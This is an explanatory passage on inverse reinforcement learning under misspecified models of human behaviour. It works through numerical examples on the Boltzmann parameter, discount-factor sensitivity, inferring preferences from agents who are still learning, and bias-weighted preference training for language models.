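A wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, so the observer still ranks the options correctly. Suppose tea is better than coffee by 1 point and the person has a β of 1, so they choose tea 73% of the time. An observer who assumes a β of 2 infers a gap of 0.5 points, and one who assumes a β of 0.5 infers a gap of 2 points, but both conclude that the person prefers tea.

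With less data, a wrong β still makes the observer too confident or too cautious, as in the corridor. A wrong β can also matter when part of the reward is already known. Suppose a café is worth 3 points more to a walker than a nearer one, but reaching it takes two extra steps, each of which loses 0.5 points. At β = 1, the walker goes there 88% of the time. An observer who knows how many points a step loses but assumes a β of 0.5 infers that the café is worth 5 points more. If roadworks increase the detour to eight extra steps, the walker would rather go to the nearer café, but this observer would still send them to the farther one. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it compares policies only in the environment where the observer watched the person.

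The theorem about β also doesn't cover most planning mistakes. Changing β makes someone's choices more or less random, but the best action is always the most likely. A person who has overlooked the second locked door opens the first one 88% of the time in the earlier example, even though this puts the gem out of reach. To reproduce that behaviour, a Boltzmann observer has to infer a reward for which opening the door is the best action. The inferred reward then has the wrong optimal policy, so even the weaker guarantee fails, whatever the value of β.

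The weaker guarantee covers planners who usually choose the best action. If a person searches far enough 70% of the time and opens the wrong door the rest of the time, the best action is still the most likely one in that state. If this is true in every state, the observer recovers the right optimal policies.

The weaker guarantee also covers the random slips that Alanqary and colleagues used in the gem puzzle, but it leaves out how bad each mistake is. In the earlier example, the agent takes the best action 94% of the time and each of three others 2% of the time, whether that action wastes a step or uses up the only key. At β = 1, the observer infers that each of the three is worse than the best action by ln 47, or about 3.9 points. The observer therefore identifies the best action correctly but concludes that using up the only key is no worse than wasting a step.

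An observer who assumes optimal behaviour has no such margin. Each set of optimal actions belongs to one class of rewards, so any different rule for choosing actions leads the observer to the wrong class for some reward. This observer also can't recover the full ranking of policies, even when the person is optimal, because optimal actions don't show how bad the other actions are.

### Small errors in the discount factor

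An observer who uses any of these three models also has to assume how the person discounts the future and what the person's actions lead to. The 2023 paper showed that a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can make the observer infer a reward with different optimal policies from the true one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even a small error of this kind can do much harm, which the 2023 paper had left open.

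One measure of the distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, none of the standard models can guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward and the true reward is below 0.5.

For example, suppose someone can go to work directly or stop at a bank on the way for a loan. Take any reward for these trips, then add 990 points for the step to the bank and subtract 1,000 points for the step after it. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 values this change at 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0, so the original and altered rewards predict the same behaviour and the observer can't tell them apart. But if the person's discount factor is 0.98, the change is worth 990 − 980 = 10 points, which could easily reverse which route is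 better.

Making the error smaller doesn't solve the problem, because the loan can always be larger. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.989, adding 9,900 points and subtracting 10,000 has the same effect.

The same trick works with transition probabilities. Suppose the observer thinks people slip on a path 10% of the time. Adding 900 points for slipping and subtracting 100 for staying upright then leaves the path's expected reward unchanged. If people really slip 11% of the time, the same change raises the expected reward by 10 points.

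Small errors in the measured behaviour can matter too. A person who slightly prefers tea might choose it 50.5% of the time, and an estimate one percentage point too low would reverse the inferred preference. Although this reversal seems harmless because the person hardly cares, the theorem also applies when the observer considers only rewards of a fixed overall size. Nearly all of that size may consist of amounts that cancel out, as in the loan, leaving a remainder that is very small and easy to get wrong.

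These results are compatible with the guarantee from Hong and colleagues because the two rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity, which requires the likelihood to fall in every direction away from its peak. This excludes cases like the loan example, where the likelihood stays flat however large the loan is. They also assume that only one reward fits the data best, and Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this second assumption. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the difference between the numbers in θ, because doubling every reward changes those numbers but not what the person prefers.

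How much a wrong model distorts the inferred reward in a particular application depends largely on which rewards the observer considers. A model of taxi drivers with 22 road features leaves little room for enormous rewards that cancel out. In the earlier example of Ann, Ben and the two cafés, a wrong discount factor distorted the inferred values only moderately, because only the cafés could have a reward. Skalse and Abate agree that such restrictions may avoid the worst cases, provided the true reward satisfies them. They recommend checking learned rewards carefully and combining behaviour with other evidence.

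### Watching someone who is still learning

These theorems all assume that the person's policy is fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its example is a film recommendation system whose user is still finding out which genres they like. The user's early choices are poor evidence of their tastes, and the system doesn't see how much they enjoyed each film.

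What the observer can learn depends on how the user learns. The user may be a "no-regret" learner, whose average regret per choice falls towards zero. Regret is the total reward the user would have earned by always choosing the best genre, minus what they actually earned.

A simple observer does well with such a user by predicting that the genre the user chose last time is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, following these predictions loses at most 1 point more in total than the user's own choices do. For tasks with several states, the extra loss is at most 1 point per state. The method works because this user's mistakes die out. It would fail for someone who gives in to the same doughnut shop every day.

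No method is guaranteed to learn how strongly a no-regret learner prefers one genre to another. Someone might try every genre ten times and then watch only thrillers. This is a no-regret strategy whether comedies are almost as good as thrillers or much worse, and the observer sees the same choices in both cases.

Boltzmann noise again makes the behaviour more informative. Suppose the user applies the Boltzmann formula to estimated rewards that gradually approach the true ones. An observer who knows β and the sum of the rewards can count how often the user picks each genre and find the rewards that would produce those frequencies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a guarantee on this method's error.

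For example, suppose thrillers are better than comedies by 1 point and β is 1. The user picks at random for the first 20 evenings and then, knowing the true rewards, picks a thriller 73% of the time. On average, thrillers make up 68% of the choices after 100 evenings, which implies a gap of 0.78 points. After 1,000 evenings, the implied gap is 0.98 points, because the random choices are only 2% of the total.

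The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that some learner of this kind can also closely match the user's choice probabilities. Such a learner would also recommend nearly the best genre.

### Training language models on human preferences

Language models are usually trained on human preferences with the Boltzmann formula, which gives the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 as 1/(1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂ are learned scores. If three people in four choose a biased answer, that answer gets a higher score at any fixed β. Horter and colleagues use a language-model judge to lower β for suspect choices, which can reverse this. If β is 0.1 for each of three biased choices and 0.9 for one sound choice, the sound choice has more influence (0.9) than the biased ones combined (0.3) when the scores are close. The judge rates the chosen answer, not the question,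 so a sound answer to a misleading question keeps its full weight. The judge supplies a normative assumption that the choices alone cannot provide, though it needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct its errors in the larger test. When half the simulated choices were biased, the model trained with the judge gave the correct answer 82.7% of the time, compared with 47.9% at a fixed β of 1. When five in six were biased, the figures were 53.5% and 1.8%.
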